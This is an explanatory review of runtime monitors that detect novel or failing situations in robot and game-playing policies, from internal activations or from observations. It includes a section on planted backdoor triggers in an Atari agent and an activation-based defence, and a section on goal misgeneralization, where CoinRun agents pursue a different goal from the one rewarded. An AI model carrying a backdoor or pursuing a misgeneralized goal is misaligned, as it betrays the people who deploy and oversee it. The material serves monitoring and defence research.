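# Detecting unsafe novel situations from a policy's internal activity

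## What it means to detect novelty from inside a policy

A policy is a trained network that maps what a robot or game agent observes to what it does next. It learns from limited experience, such as human demonstrations or its own trial and error, and there is no general reason to trust its actions in situations far from that experience. A runtime monitor is a separate, usually much smaller program that runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm at signs of trouble. Input-space monitors compare the raw observation, such as a camera image, with the training data. Internal-state monitors read the intermediate values that the policy computes as it turns an observation into an action.

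The policy computes those numbers in layers. Each layer takes the previous layer's output and computes a new list of numbers, called its activations, often several thousand at every step. Policies with memory also pass along a hidden state from one step to the next. This state depends on the whole attempt so far as well as the current image. A rollout, or episode, is one attempt, from the starting state to success, failure or a step limit.

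When a robot has learned to put a cup on a shelf, new wallpaper changes most of the pixels in its camera image but may not affect the grasp, while turning the cup so that its handle faces the wall can make the grasp fail even though few pixels change. A detector that measures distances between images would wrongly rank the new wallpaper as the more serious change. Internal detection rests on the hope that training has taught the network to discard information about the wallpaper and keep information about the handle. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) takes this approach by reusing the policy's own observation encoder in its detector, on the argument that anomalies in the encoder's output indicate failure better than unusual raw observations do.

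Training does not always remove irrelevant visual details, such as wallpaper, from a policy's internal activity. According to *ActProbe* (2026), the deeper features of robot policies entangle the look of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a small detector has trouble learning from them and transfers poorly to new tasks. Reading activations also requires access to the network, which the makers of closed models do not give. And some networks never represent the novelty, so a detector cannot find it in their activations. For example, the agent in the platform game CoinRun did not register that the coin had moved.

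### Novelty, failure and danger

A situation is novel if it is unlike the training data. A rollout fails if the policy does not complete its task, and it is dangerous if it could cause harm, whether or not the policy completes the task. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue that a monitor's job is to catch the model's errors, so researchers should score it on how well it does that. In their experiments on standard datasets, very good novelty-detection results could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by novelty detection did not identify the one that was best at catching errors.

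A detector can tell unfamiliar situations from familiar ones without predicting which attempts will fail. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, a Stanford dissertation, tested detectors on a simulated pair of robot arms that close the lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of attempts on familiar boxes and 41% on boxes of unfamiliar size. One detector compared the output of the policy's encoder with the encoder's output in earlier successful rollouts. On familiar boxes, it raised an alarm in only about 4% of rollouts (2% of the successes and a quarter of the failures). On unfamiliar boxes, it raised an alarm in every rollout, after 1.6 seconds on average in the failed ones, so the alarm did not separate failures from successes.

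Agia's own detector checks whether the policy's successive action plans agree with one another. On the unfamiliar boxes, it caught 99% of the failures and raised no alarm on 93% of the successes, but it took 14.7 seconds on average to raise an alarm. The encoder's alarm came 13 seconds sooner, and 59% of the attempts it would have stopped were going to fail. Which detector is better depends on how harmful it is to interrupt the policy.

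In two simulated assembly tasks, *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning* (2023) found that using a novelty detector and a failure detector together worked better than using either alone. This may be because novelty detection picks up unfamiliar states coarsely, while failure detection picks up small deviations at critical points of the task, though the experiment did not test this explanation separately.

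Whether a robot behaves dangerously is a separate question from whether it completes its task. A robot can close a box but damage the lids, which counts as a success if the only criterion is a closed box. Agia removed successes with unacceptable behaviour, such as jitter, from the calibration data by hand, because a detector calibrated on them would treat that behaviour as normal. Conversely, a robot that stalls in mid-air has failed without hurting anything. The dissertation therefore uses a fast monitor to detect erratic motion and a slow one to detect lack of progress.

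### Four moments in a failing rollout

*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that has to put a carrot in a bowl, grasps the carrot properly and fails only at the placement. If the cause is an unfamiliar bowl shape, the novelty appears as soon as the bowl enters the camera's view. The internal signal may change immediately, or only when the policy begins to compute the placement. Failure onset, the point at which the task starts to fail, occurs when the gripper moves to the wrong spot. The last moment when an available response can still save the attempt comes some time later.

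That last moment depends on the response, so an automatic stop that takes a tenth of a second has a later deadline than a human operator who needs five seconds to take over. Lead time, the time between the alarm and this deadline, therefore depends on both the detector and the fallback. The deadline is also the hardest of the four moments to establish, and the RESCUE study aims to measure it. The moments can come in a different order, and some may not occur at all. There were failures with the familiar boxes, where nothing was obviously novel, and many of the unfamiliar boxes led to no failure.

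Common scoring rules give a detector credit even if its alarm comes after the failure has begun. Agia follows a usual convention, counting a failure as caught if the alarm comes at any step of the failed rollout, and reports the detection time separately. The longer a rollout continues after the failure begins, the more time a detector has to get credit for a late alarm. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) found that in failed simulated attempts by OpenVLA, an open robot model, 64 to 66% of the frames came after failure onset, because the simulator ran on to the step limit. On a physical robot, whose operator stopped failing attempts early, the share was 9 to 14%, or about two seconds.

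### From activations to an alarm

Most internal detectors share the same general design, which the system of Park and colleagues illustrates. The first step is to choose which activations to use. The robot model OpenVLA produces its actions token by token, as a language model produces words, and the detector averages its activations across layers and across the robot's directions of movement. Another robot model, π0, produces a chunk of actions at once by refining random noise in several passes. For π0, the detector uses the hidden state just before the output stage of the last pass.

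The detector next averages the activations over short windows, which removes some of the jitter between neighbouring steps. Windows of four steps worked best for OpenVLA and windows of eight for π0, which also replans every eight steps. Averaging adds a delay, since each new average is complete only at the end of its window.

Each summary then needs a score. A classic choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a vector h lies from the mean μ of the training features, scaled by how much the features vary in each direction:

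D(h) = √[(h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)]

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the training features, which records how much each feature varies and how each pair varies together. Consider two activations with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a Euclidean distance of about 1.41 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are √(0.4/0.36), or about 1.05, and √(3.6/0.36), or about 3.16. The second point's distance is larger because one activation is rarely high while the other is low, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

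Researchers compare scores mainly with two summary figures, AUROC and balanced accuracy. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen failure scores higher than a randomly chosen success, and 0.5 is chance. If three failed rollouts score 5, 4 and 2 and two successful ones score 3 and 1, the failure scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. AUROC requires no threshold, so it does not determine when an alarm would sound or how often it would be false. Balanced accuracy, which does require a threshold, is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes that raise no alarm. Plain accuracy can make a poor detector look good. The encoder detector on familiar boxes reaches about 91% accuracy, no better than a detector that never raises an alarm, while its balanced accuracy is 0.62.

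Mahalanobis distance does only moderately well on real policies. With OpenVLA on simulated household tasks, Park and colleagues measured a balanced accuracy of 0.670 on the tasks used to fit the detector and 0.513, close to guessing, on held-out tasks. With π0, it fell from 0.788 to 0.634. They gave the method examples of both failure and success, so a lack of failure data does not explain the drop. On a physical arm moving cubes, accuracy was almost equal, at 0.683 and 0.681, which suggests that the drop depends on how much the held-out tasks differ from the others.

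A single step is weak evidence, so detectors usually combine scores over time. Agia adds up the scores of all steps so far, which makes a small but persistent excess easier to detect. Park and colleagues train a small recurrent network that takes all summaries so far and outputs one failure score between 0 and 1. When the combined score crosses a threshold, the system triggers its fallback, which is to stop, reset, hand over to a person or switch to a safer controller.

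### Setting the threshold

False alarms add up over a rollout. Suppose a detector has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm at each step, independent of the other steps. Over 220 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm needlessly interrupting a good attempt is 1 − 0.999²²⁰, or about 20%. To keep that chance at 5%, the designer would have to cut the chance per step to about 0.023%.

Conformal calibration deals with this by treating the whole rollout as the unit. The designer collects successful rollouts that were not used to train the detector and records the highest score in each. With 19 such rollouts, the threshold can be the largest of these scores. If a new successful rollout comes from the same distribution, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance that it exceeds all the others is at most 1 in 20. In general, for n rollouts and a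 permitted false-alarm rate δ, the threshold is the score at rank (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, counting from the lowest.

The guarantee requires the calibration rollouts and the new rollout to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would make no statistical difference. Steps within a rollout may depend on one another in any way. The lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee depends on the number of calibration rollouts, and with ten it is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Agia had ten for a physical robot, and the detector raised a false alarm in one of ten successful test attempts.

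Park and colleagues vary the threshold over the rollout because normal scores also rise and fall during a task. They report accuracies averaged over permitted false-alarm rates of 15, 20 and 25%. These rates are high, since a robot that interrupted one in four good attempts would frustrate most users.

Exchangeability breaks when a situation is novel. Agia's experiment set the encoder detector's threshold from fifty successful rollouts, with a target of 5% false alarms. The actual rate was 2% on familiar boxes and 100% on unfamiliar ones. Calibrating on human demonstrations instead of the policy's own rollouts is a milder mismatch, but it also produced many more false alarms. Agia attributes this to small errors that carry the policy into states the demonstrators did not visit. Calibrating on successes alone also puts no bound on the share of failures that the detector misses.

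### How delay trades against false alarms

A higher threshold means fewer false alarms and a later alarm when something really has changed. Statisticians have studied this exchange since the 1950s, and the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, is their standard instrument. The survey by Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, sets out the theory. Observations x₁, x₂ and so on follow a density f₀ until an unknown moment and a density f₁ afterwards. At each step the test computes the log-likelihood ratio ℓ(x) = ln[f₁(x)/f₀(x)], which is positive when the observation fits the changed state better, and updates a running total:

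Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓ(xₙ))

The detector raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. Before the change, ℓ is negative on average, so W keeps falling back to zero. After the change, W climbs by an average of D per step, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two densities, or the information gained per step.

*Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) states that a threshold b gives a mean time to false alarm of at least eᵇ steps. A designer who wants a mean of at least γ steps can therefore set b = ln γ. A total that climbs by D per step then takes about ln γ / D steps to reach the threshold, which gives the delay formula. Xie and colleagues report that, to a first approximation, no other test can achieve a shorter delay for large γ.

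For a Gaussian signal whose mean shifts by θ standard deviations, D = θ²/2. With one false alarm per 10,000 steps, ln γ is 9.21. A shift of one standard deviation gives a delay of 9.21/0.5, about 18 steps, and a shift of half a standard deviation gives 9.21/0.125, about 74, so halving the shift quadruples the estimated delay. Both estimates are too high at realistic settings. Moustakides, Polunchenko and Tartakovsky (2009), in *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, solved the underlying equations numerically and found delays of 14.8 and 48.6 steps. Much of the gap arises because ln γ is a higher threshold than necessary. A threshold of 7.36 is enough for the larger shift.

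| Mean steps between false alarms | Shift of 1 s.d., formula | Shift of 1 s.d., Moustakides and colleagues | Shift of 0.5 s.d., formula | Shift of 0.5 s.d., Moustakides and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 | 5.9 | 36.8 | 14.4 |
| 1,000 | 13.8 | 10.3 | 55.3 | 30.6 |
| 10,000 | 18.4 | 14.8 | 73.7 | 48.6 |

In rollouts of 220 steps, a rate of one false alarm per 1,000 steps spoils about 20% of the good attempts, and one per 10,000 spoils about 2%. Moving to the lower rate adds fewer than five steps of delay for the larger shift and 18 for the smaller one. For a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, Moustakides and colleagues computed delays of 243 steps at the higher rate and 605 at the lower, so on average the rollout would end before the alarm at either rate. Accumulating the signal across steps is still far better than judging each step alone. A single-step threshold with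 one false alarm per 10,000 steps sits at 3.7 standard deviations, and after a shift of one standard deviation the signal crosses it only about once in 300 steps.

Policies violate the assumptions behind these figures in several ways. Nobody knows f₁ for a novelty that has not happened yet, and f₀ changes as the robot goes from reaching to grasping to placing. The most serious problem is that activations are correlated over time. Each step's activations largely repeat the previous ones because successive camera images are similar and a recurrent hidden state carries over by design. Polunchenko and Raghavan (2017), in *Comparative Performance Analysis of the Cumulative Sum Chart and the Shiryaev-Roberts Procedure*, note that tests designed for independent observations lead to "seriously misleading conclusions" on correlated data.

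A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Let each value equal 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh noise. A chance excursion then lasts for many steps, and CUSUM adds it in again at every one of them. The variance of a long sum is 19 times what it would be under independence, so false alarms come much sooner than the formula promises. (For a detector that judges each step alone, correlation works the other way: false alarms bunch together in fewer rollouts, and the true rate lies below the 20% computed above.)

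Statisticians can repair the test by running it on the part of each value that the previous value does not predict. Polunchenko and Raghavan show that this restores the textbook problem if only the drift of the process changes. Detection still takes longer than in the textbook case, because a change that eventually moves the signal by one of the signal's standard deviations moves the unpredicted part by only 0.23 of that part's standard deviation. The same formula then gives a delay of about 350 steps instead of 18.

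For a layer with thousands of activations, the repair would also require a good model of how each set of activations depends on the previous ones, and errors in that model would cause errors in the alarm. Conformal calibration on whole rollouts avoids this problem for false alarms because it allows any correlation within a rollout. It gives no formula for the delay, so researchers have to measure that on rollouts that fail.

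## Game-playing and simulated control agents: feature distances against observation checks

Games and simulated machines make detection delay easy to measure, because a researcher can change the level, the gravity or a sensor at a chosen step and count the steps until the alarm. That is why they were the first setting for work on novelty detection in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. The results from before 2025 come from small networks on simple tasks, so they are a poor guide to how well a detector would work on a large robot model. But that early work began a comparison that continues, between detectors that read the policy's own uncertainty or features and detectors that ignore the policy and check whether its observations develop as they did in training.

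### Uncertainty in the agent's own outputs

*Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning* (Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2024) credits a group in Munich with the first practical method. It applies to agents with a value network, which estimates how much reward each available action will eventually bring. Different networks that fit the same experience agree where that experience was plentiful but can disagree elsewhere, so their disagreement can serve as a novelty score.

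*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) compared two ways of measuring that disagreement. The first used an ensemble of ten output heads on shared layers and took the variance of their estimates as the score. The second took the variance over 40 or 80 passes through a single network with concrete dropout, which switches off random units on each pass and learns how many to switch off in each layer.

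The agents learned to walk from the left room of a small grid to a goal in the right room. The experimenters then moved the start right and the goal left, one column at a time. In a second task, landing a spacecraft, they moved the landing pad. They scored the detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unfamiliar samples that raise an alarm). On the grid, the ensembles' F1 rose from 0.674 for the smallest shift to 0.958 for the fifth, and on the landing task it reached 0.903. Dropout's F1 ranged from 0.020 to 0.738 on the grid and from 0.280 to 0.484 on the landing task, with no clear relation to the size of the shift.

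The ensemble's uncertainty also rose as the agent's reward fell, so it carried some information about failure as well as novelty. With dropout, uncertainty fell sharply between the second and third shifts, even though the reward also fell.

The ensemble's lowest F1 score, 0.674, is weak. If familiar and unfamiliar samples are equally common, a detector that always raises an alarm scores 0.667. The threshold was also low, at one standard deviation above the mean uncertainty in training. If uncertainty followed a bell curve, about 16% of familiar steps would exceed it.

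Policy entropy is a simpler score, for agents that choose actions at random according to learned probabilities. It measures how evenly the policy π spreads its probability over the actions a available in a state s:

H(s) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

With four actions, equal probabilities give an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39, while 97% on one action and 1% on each of the others gives 0.17. Training usually rewards decisive action, so entropy should fall in familiar states and might stay high in new ones.

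Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020), in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification*, tested policy entropy as a novelty score on CoinRun, a game that generates new levels automatically. They trained 40 agents on four levels each and kept the eight that reached the maximum reward. They counted every state from a newly generated level as novel. After training, policy entropy gave a median AUROC of 0.63, with individual agents ranging from 0.52 to 0.76. An autoencoder, which compresses and rebuilds the screen image, reached 0.65 when its rebuilding error was used as the score, without using the policy.

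Entropy did better, at 0.74, when the researchers computed it from a copy of the policy saved after the first of 150 training updates. This goes against the reason for using entropy, since a policy that has barely begun to learn cannot have become decisive in familiar states. The researchers suspect that the network first learns general visual features and later concentrates on those that matter for reward. Using the early copy also means running a second network beside the acting policy, so the score no longer measures the acting policy's own indecision.

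The labels may make the finished policies look somewhat worse than they are. When a policy plays a new level confidently and well, its entropy is low, and the test counts this as a missed detection even though safety didn't require an alarm.

### Distances in the feature layer

Entropy reduces the network's computation to a few action probabilities. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use the features from which the network computes those probabilities. Their detector, MDX, applies the Mahalanobis distance separately for each action. It groups the training states by the action the policy chose, finds the mean feature vector μₐ of each group, and scores a new state by its distance to the nearest group:

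D²(s) = minₐ [f(s) − μₐ]ᵀ Σ⁻¹ [f(s) − μₐ]

Here f(s) is the feature vector and Σ is the covariance within the groups. Grouping matters because a network trained to choose between actions tends to cluster states by action. Suppose that one feature is near −5 when the agent moves left and near +5 when it moves right, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A new state with the value 0 is five standard deviations from both group means, but a detector with a single overall mean would rate it as normal because it lies exactly on that mean.

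If the features within each group follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared distance to the correct group follows a chi-squared distribution, so the designer can look up a threshold for any false-alarm rate. The actual rate is sensitive to errors in the covariance estimate. With 100 features, the threshold for 5% false alarms is 124.3. If the features' variance in deployment is 10% higher than estimated, the rate rises to about 18%.

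Zhang and colleagues add a robust version, which limits the influence of outliers on the estimated mean and covariance, and a conformal version, which drops the Gaussian assumption. Even if the false-alarm rate is accurately set at 5%, that is far too high if it applies to each state, because false alarms add up over an episode.

The detector was tested on classical control tasks, Atari games and simulated driving. The tests covered random noise, adversarial changes (small alterations an attacker computes to mislead the network) and states from outside the training distribution. The results support using feature distance as a general-purpose novelty score. Mahalanobis scores in robot models are a harder case, discussed with FIPER and VLA-FAIL.

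### Predicting the next observation

A detector outside the policy can learn how the environment normally responds to actions. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) built the best-known example, PEDM, in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. PEDM is an ensemble of networks that each predict a probability distribution over the next state from the current state and action. It draws several predictions from each network and uses the smallest error as its anomaly score, so a transition gets a high score only if none of the predictions is close to what happened.

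Haider and colleagues changed gravity and multiplied body velocities in four simulated machines, including a pole balanced on a cart and a running robot. Nasvytis and colleagues report that PEDM beat the other detectors in almost all of these tests. With noisy sensors, it tied with an earlier recurrent predictor.

Nasvytis and colleagues then pointed out that these tests used either noise that was independent from step to step or a constant change, such as weaker gravity. The tests did not include runs of related errors, such as those caused by a smudge on a camera lens, where each error may be too small to stand out.

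A simple case shows why a detector that scores single steps can miss such an anomaly. Suppose a sensor always has noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and each value is independent of the last. After a fault, the variance stays at 1 but successive values have a correlation of 0.95. Any one value is as likely as before, so a score based on single values has an AUROC of 0.5. A predictor trained on the original noise does no better. In that noise, the last value doesn't help predict the next, so the predictor always outputs 0 and its error depends only on the new value. The change is obvious in pairs of values, because the standard deviation of the difference between neighbours falls from 1.41 to 0.32.

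Nasvytis and colleagues ran almost this experiment. On a plain series of noise, PEDM's AUROC was 0.51 when the correlation was between neighbouring steps and 0.50 when it was between steps two apart. Their own detector, DEXTER, reached 0.89 and 0.83 respectively. It takes the last ten observations and computes many statistics for each sensor channel, such as the median, the number of peaks and the correlation between steps. It then passes them to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random values and treats a point as anomalous if it takes few splits to separate it from the rest.

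They also tested simulated machines, and the clearest contrast came from Reacher, a robot arm. PEDM scored between 0.81 and 0.87 when sensor noise became correlated between neighbouring steps, and 0.50 or 0.51 when the correlation skipped a step. A model that uses only the previous step has no direct access to the second pattern.

The researchers added the CUSUM test to both detectors to turn their scores into alarms, and aimed for false alarms in 1% of normal episodes. Episodes lasted about 200 steps, and a missed anomaly counted as the full episode length, so an average near 200 means the detector almost always missed the anomaly.

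| Anomaly | PEDM with CUSUM, steps to alarm | DEXTER with CUSUM, steps to alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, medium sensor noise, neighbouring steps correlated | 133.0 | 13.1 |
| Reacher, medium sensor noise, neighbouring steps correlated | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| Reacher, medium sensor noise, every second step correlated | 193.6 | 197.1 |
| Cart and pole, minor change in applied force | 127.1 | 48.2 |
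| Cart and pole, severe change in applied force | 1.1 | 200.0 |

The last two rows reflect a wider pattern on the cart and pole. PEDM caught five kinds of severe change in one to three steps on average, while DEXTER took at least 50. DEXTER was faster for minor changes, taking 42 to 48 steps while PEDM took 76 to 200. An abrupt fault immediately produces the large prediction error that PEDM looks for, whereas DEXTER's window of ten observations needs time to fill with abnormal data. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two methods.

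DEXTER's false-alarm rate would exceed its 1% target if its code follows the published pseudocode. The pseudocode sets the threshold from a plain running sum of the excess scores, but the alarm uses the CUSUM total, which cannot fall below zero and so is never lower than the plain sum. With independent scores and long episodes, about 2% of normal episodes would cross the threshold instead of 1%. The rate would also grow with episode length, because the test subtracts only the average normal score, so chance variation can build up in the total.

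### Unfamiliar states and changed physics

An agent can fail when it reaches a state it rarely visited in training, or when an action has a different effect than it did in training. Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) try to detect both in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*. They train five conditional autoencoders, each of which compresses and rebuilds the next state given the current one. A large rebuilding error means training rarely or never contained such a transition.

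Their tests used four simulated tasks with 2,000 episodes each. Half the episodes ran in the unaltered environment, a quarter had random disturbances to the actions, and a quarter had random physical settings, such as a different gravity or pole length. They compared one internal score, the dropout form of the Munich group's value-uncertainty method, with three external ones.

| Task | Rare states: value uncertainty | Rare states: transition estimation | Changed physics: value uncertainty | Changed physics: PEDM | Changed physics: DEXTER | Changed physics: transition estimation |
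|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft landing | 0.850 | 0.852 | 0.583 | 0.632 | 0.581 | 0.714 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.877 | 0.936 | 0.376 | 0.853 | 0.512 | 0.860 |
| Pendulum | 0.823 | 0.797 | 0.614 | 0.700 | 0.579 | 0.696 |
| Cart and pole | 0.755 | 0.771 | 0.669 | 0.647 | 0.633 | 0.737 |

The figures are AUROCs. Value uncertainty was about as good as transition estimation at recognising rare states, which shows that dropout does not always perform as poorly as it did in 2020. Value uncertainty did much worse when the physics changed, and fell below chance on the four-legged robot. This is probably because a robot in altered gravity can still pass through familiar states, where the value network's uncertainty would be low. The network predicts future reward and does not compare the next observation with a prediction.

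The guarantee in the title concerns detection: the method is supposed to catch at least a share 1 − δ of the anomalies, where the designer picks δ. This is weaker than it sounds because it assumes that anomalies produce errors at least as large as familiar transitions do. The calibration data can't establish this, since they contain only familiar transitions and can't determine how large the errors will be in an unknown environment.

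The false-alarm rate is also very high. For δ = 0.05, the threshold lies at the fifth percentile of the familiar errors, so about 95% of them exceed it. The detector raises an alarm when all five autoencoders exceed the threshold, so it must raise one on between 75 and 95% of familiar transitions. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false-alarm rate, and they use several autoencoders to reduce it. A usable system would need a much higher threshold, at which the guaranteed detection rate would be very low. They did not measure detection delay, but they note that training on states two steps apart makes detection more accurate but slower.

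### Observation checks in 2026

The 2023 dynamics model is still competitive. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) compared eight detectors that work outside the policy on the spacecraft landing task. They fitted each detector to 30 normal episodes and tested it on nine kinds of anomaly, with 20 episodes of each. Their version of PEDM had the highest average AUROC, at 0.874, followed by time-series features at 0.839. A Mahalanobis distance on the recorded observations and transitions averaged 0.649, but this is not evidence against MDX, which measures the distance in the policy's features.

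Sensor noise, sensor dropout and scrambled readings were almost perfectly detectable, with a best AUROC of at least 0.998 for each. Delayed observations were much harder to detect, at 0.697. A delayed reading looks normal by itself, and only its relation to the surrounding states and actions is wrong. The hardest anomaly to detect, with a best AUROC of 0.636, changed the spacecraft's motion only while the main engine fired.

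One detector measures how fast nearby trajectories move apart. It had seemed to do well because its score changed during a normal episode. When Mittag and colleagues compared anomalous steps with normal steps from the same point in the episode, the detector's average fell to 0.539.

To test internal detectors fairly, the benchmark would need to feed the policy altered observations while it acts. For five of the nine anomalies, Mittag and colleagues altered the recorded observations only after the episode had ended. The policy had acted on clean observations, so its activations during the episode contained no trace of the anomaly.

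*RAPT* (Munn, Tidd and colleagues, 2026) also applies observation checks to a physical robot, monitoring a 29-joint Unitree G1 humanoid 50 times a second. The monitor is a recurrent network trained on normal motion in simulation. At each step it takes about 140 readings from the robot's body, such as joint positions and velocities, and outputs an expected value and a variance for each. An error in a usually steady reading therefore counts for more than the same error in a noisy one. The monitor has its own hidden state but does not read the policy's.

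A short normal run on the robot sets the thresholds, to allow for constant differences between simulation and reality. The monitor then raises an alarm if any single reading is too unlikely or if the readings are too unlikely on average. The first rule matters because faults often affect only a few joints. If the score of one reading rises by 5, the average score over 140 readings rises by less than 0.04. In ablation tests, using the maximum instead of the mean raised the detection rate by 14 percentage points on average, more than any other design choice tested.

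Munn and colleagues tested RAPT on simulated walking, throwing and two dances, using 15 kinds of fault in sensors, physics and communication. They fixed the false-alarm rate at 0.5% of episodes, far stricter than in most of the work above. RAPT caught between 67 and 75% of the faulty episodes, depending on the task, while the strongest rival caught between 30 and 44%. The gap looks much smaller in average AUROC, at 0.92 against 0.77, because AUROC covers all false-alarm rates and not just low ones.

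On the physical robot, the full system caught 18 of 24 runs disturbed by pushes, soft ground, added loads, obstacles and the like. A plain check for readings outside their normal range caught 15, and the learned monitor without that check caught 16. There were no false alarms in three normal runs, but three runs are too few to establish a low rate. A monitor that raised false alarms in 63% of normal runs would still raise none in three runs about 5% of the time.

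Scoring a step takes 1.6 of the 20 milliseconds available, so almost all of the delay comes from the time a disturbance takes to affect the readings. The operators chose the responses in advance: standing still, stepping back from an obstacle, or increasing the joints' damping for a controlled fall. A controlled fall can limit the damage even when the alarm comes too late to keep the robot upright.

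### Planted triggers

All of these external checks depend on the anomaly leaving some trace in the observations, but a backdoor can be designed to leave almost none. An attacker plants a backdoor in a network during training, so that the agent acts normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears, and then acts as the attacker intended. In *Mitigating Deep Reinforcement Learning Backdoors in the Neural Activation Space* (2024), Vyas, Hicks and Mavroudis studied triggers in the Atari game Breakout that blend in with ordinary screens. Existing defences that clean the observations before the policy receives them had trouble with these triggers because the screens contained little that was statistically unusual.

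Vyas and colleagues found that the policy's activation patterns differed when a trigger was present, no matter how well it was hidden on the screen. This is to be expected, because the trigger has to change the agent's action and so must change the network's computation somewhere between the screen and the output. Their defence trains a small classifier on activations collected during clean play, so the designer needs no example of the trigger. The classifier then checks activations at runtime so that the system can block the action when they look abnormal. Even lightweight classifiers prevented malicious actions with considerable accuracy.

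The experiments cover a single game. The attacker has an important advantage because they trained the network that the detector reads. If they expected this defence, they might also try to keep the activations close to normal. The classifier cannot tell a trigger from a harmless situation missing from the clean data, so its false-alarm rate depends on how much of normal play those data cover.

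## The CoinRun agent that did not register the moved coin

A backdoor trigger has to change the network's computation, because it changes what the agent does. Other kinds of novelty are a problem because the agent carries on as before when it should act differently. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) studied such a case in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, using CoinRun, the game in which policy entropy did poorly as a general novelty score. They let an agent ask an expert for help and tested whether the agent's internal activity showed when it should ask.

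### Goal misgeneralization

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the ordinary game, the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that has learned to go right earns the same reward as one that has learned to reach the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on such levels and then put the coin in random places. The agents still cleared the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and went on to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. When they made the end wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there,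 so its goal seems to have been "go right" rather than "go to the wall".

In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues contrast this with a plain loss of capability. One agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When its view was flipped upside down, it got stuck. When the bot visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it capably and collected penalties, even though its observations included the reward. A monitor that looks for indecision has a fair chance of catching the first failure but could miss the second, where the action probabilities may look as decisive as they did in training.

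An agent that runs to the right will still hit some coins by accident. In a separate study, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The reward an agent earns with a detector therefore means little until it is compared with what the agent earns on its own.

### Asking an expert for help

Trinh and colleagues trained a "weak" agent on ordinary levels with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. They trained a second agent, the "expert", on levels with the coin moved, to stand in for a human supervisor. The weak agent then played the moved-coin levels. Whenever a detector's score crossed its threshold, the expert's action replaced the weak agent's for that step. Each test covered 1,000 seeds, the numbers from which the game generates its levels. A run scored 10 if the agent reached the coin and 0 otherwise.

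The value of supervisors' time varies by setting, so the researchers did not set a penalty for requesting help. They compared detectors by average reward when each requested help on the same share of steps. The share has to be the same because a useless detector that requests help at every step earns the same reward as the expert.

The thresholds were percentiles of the weak agent's scores on ordinary levels. With a threshold at the 20th percentile of confidence, the agent asks for help on 20% of ordinary steps, where it needs none. Over a whole level, nearly every successful run would contain a false alarm. That may be tolerable when an alarm only leads to one request for help, but not when it stops a robot.

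### Scores from the action probabilities

The first five detectors used the agent's action outputs. One used the probability of the most likely action, and another used the probability of the action the agent sampled. Two more used the logits of those actions, which are the raw outputs before the network converts them to probabilities. The fifth used the entropy of the action probabilities. With any of the five, the agent earned more reward than it did without help, even when it asked for help very rarely. The five detectors did not differ significantly.

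The agent's requests for help were poorly timed. It rarely asked when it encountered the coin in the middle of a level, and most often asked at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin. Late requests still raised the reward because the coin stays where it is and the expert can lead the character back. They would not help with a mistake that can't be undone, such as a robot dropping a glass.

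Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent at the wall realises there is no coin and that the level is not ending as expected. This is hard to reconcile with their later conclusion that the agent's features do not represent the coin. A simpler explanation is that training levels ended when the character touched the coin beside the wall, so the agent had little or no practice choosing actions while against the wall.

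The measure also doesn't show how late the requests came, because it counts a request at the wall the same as one before the coin. Under the game's original rules (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018), a level ends only when the character dies, collects the coin or has used 1,000 steps. An agent that misses the coin can therefore spend much of the run at the wall and use most of its help there.

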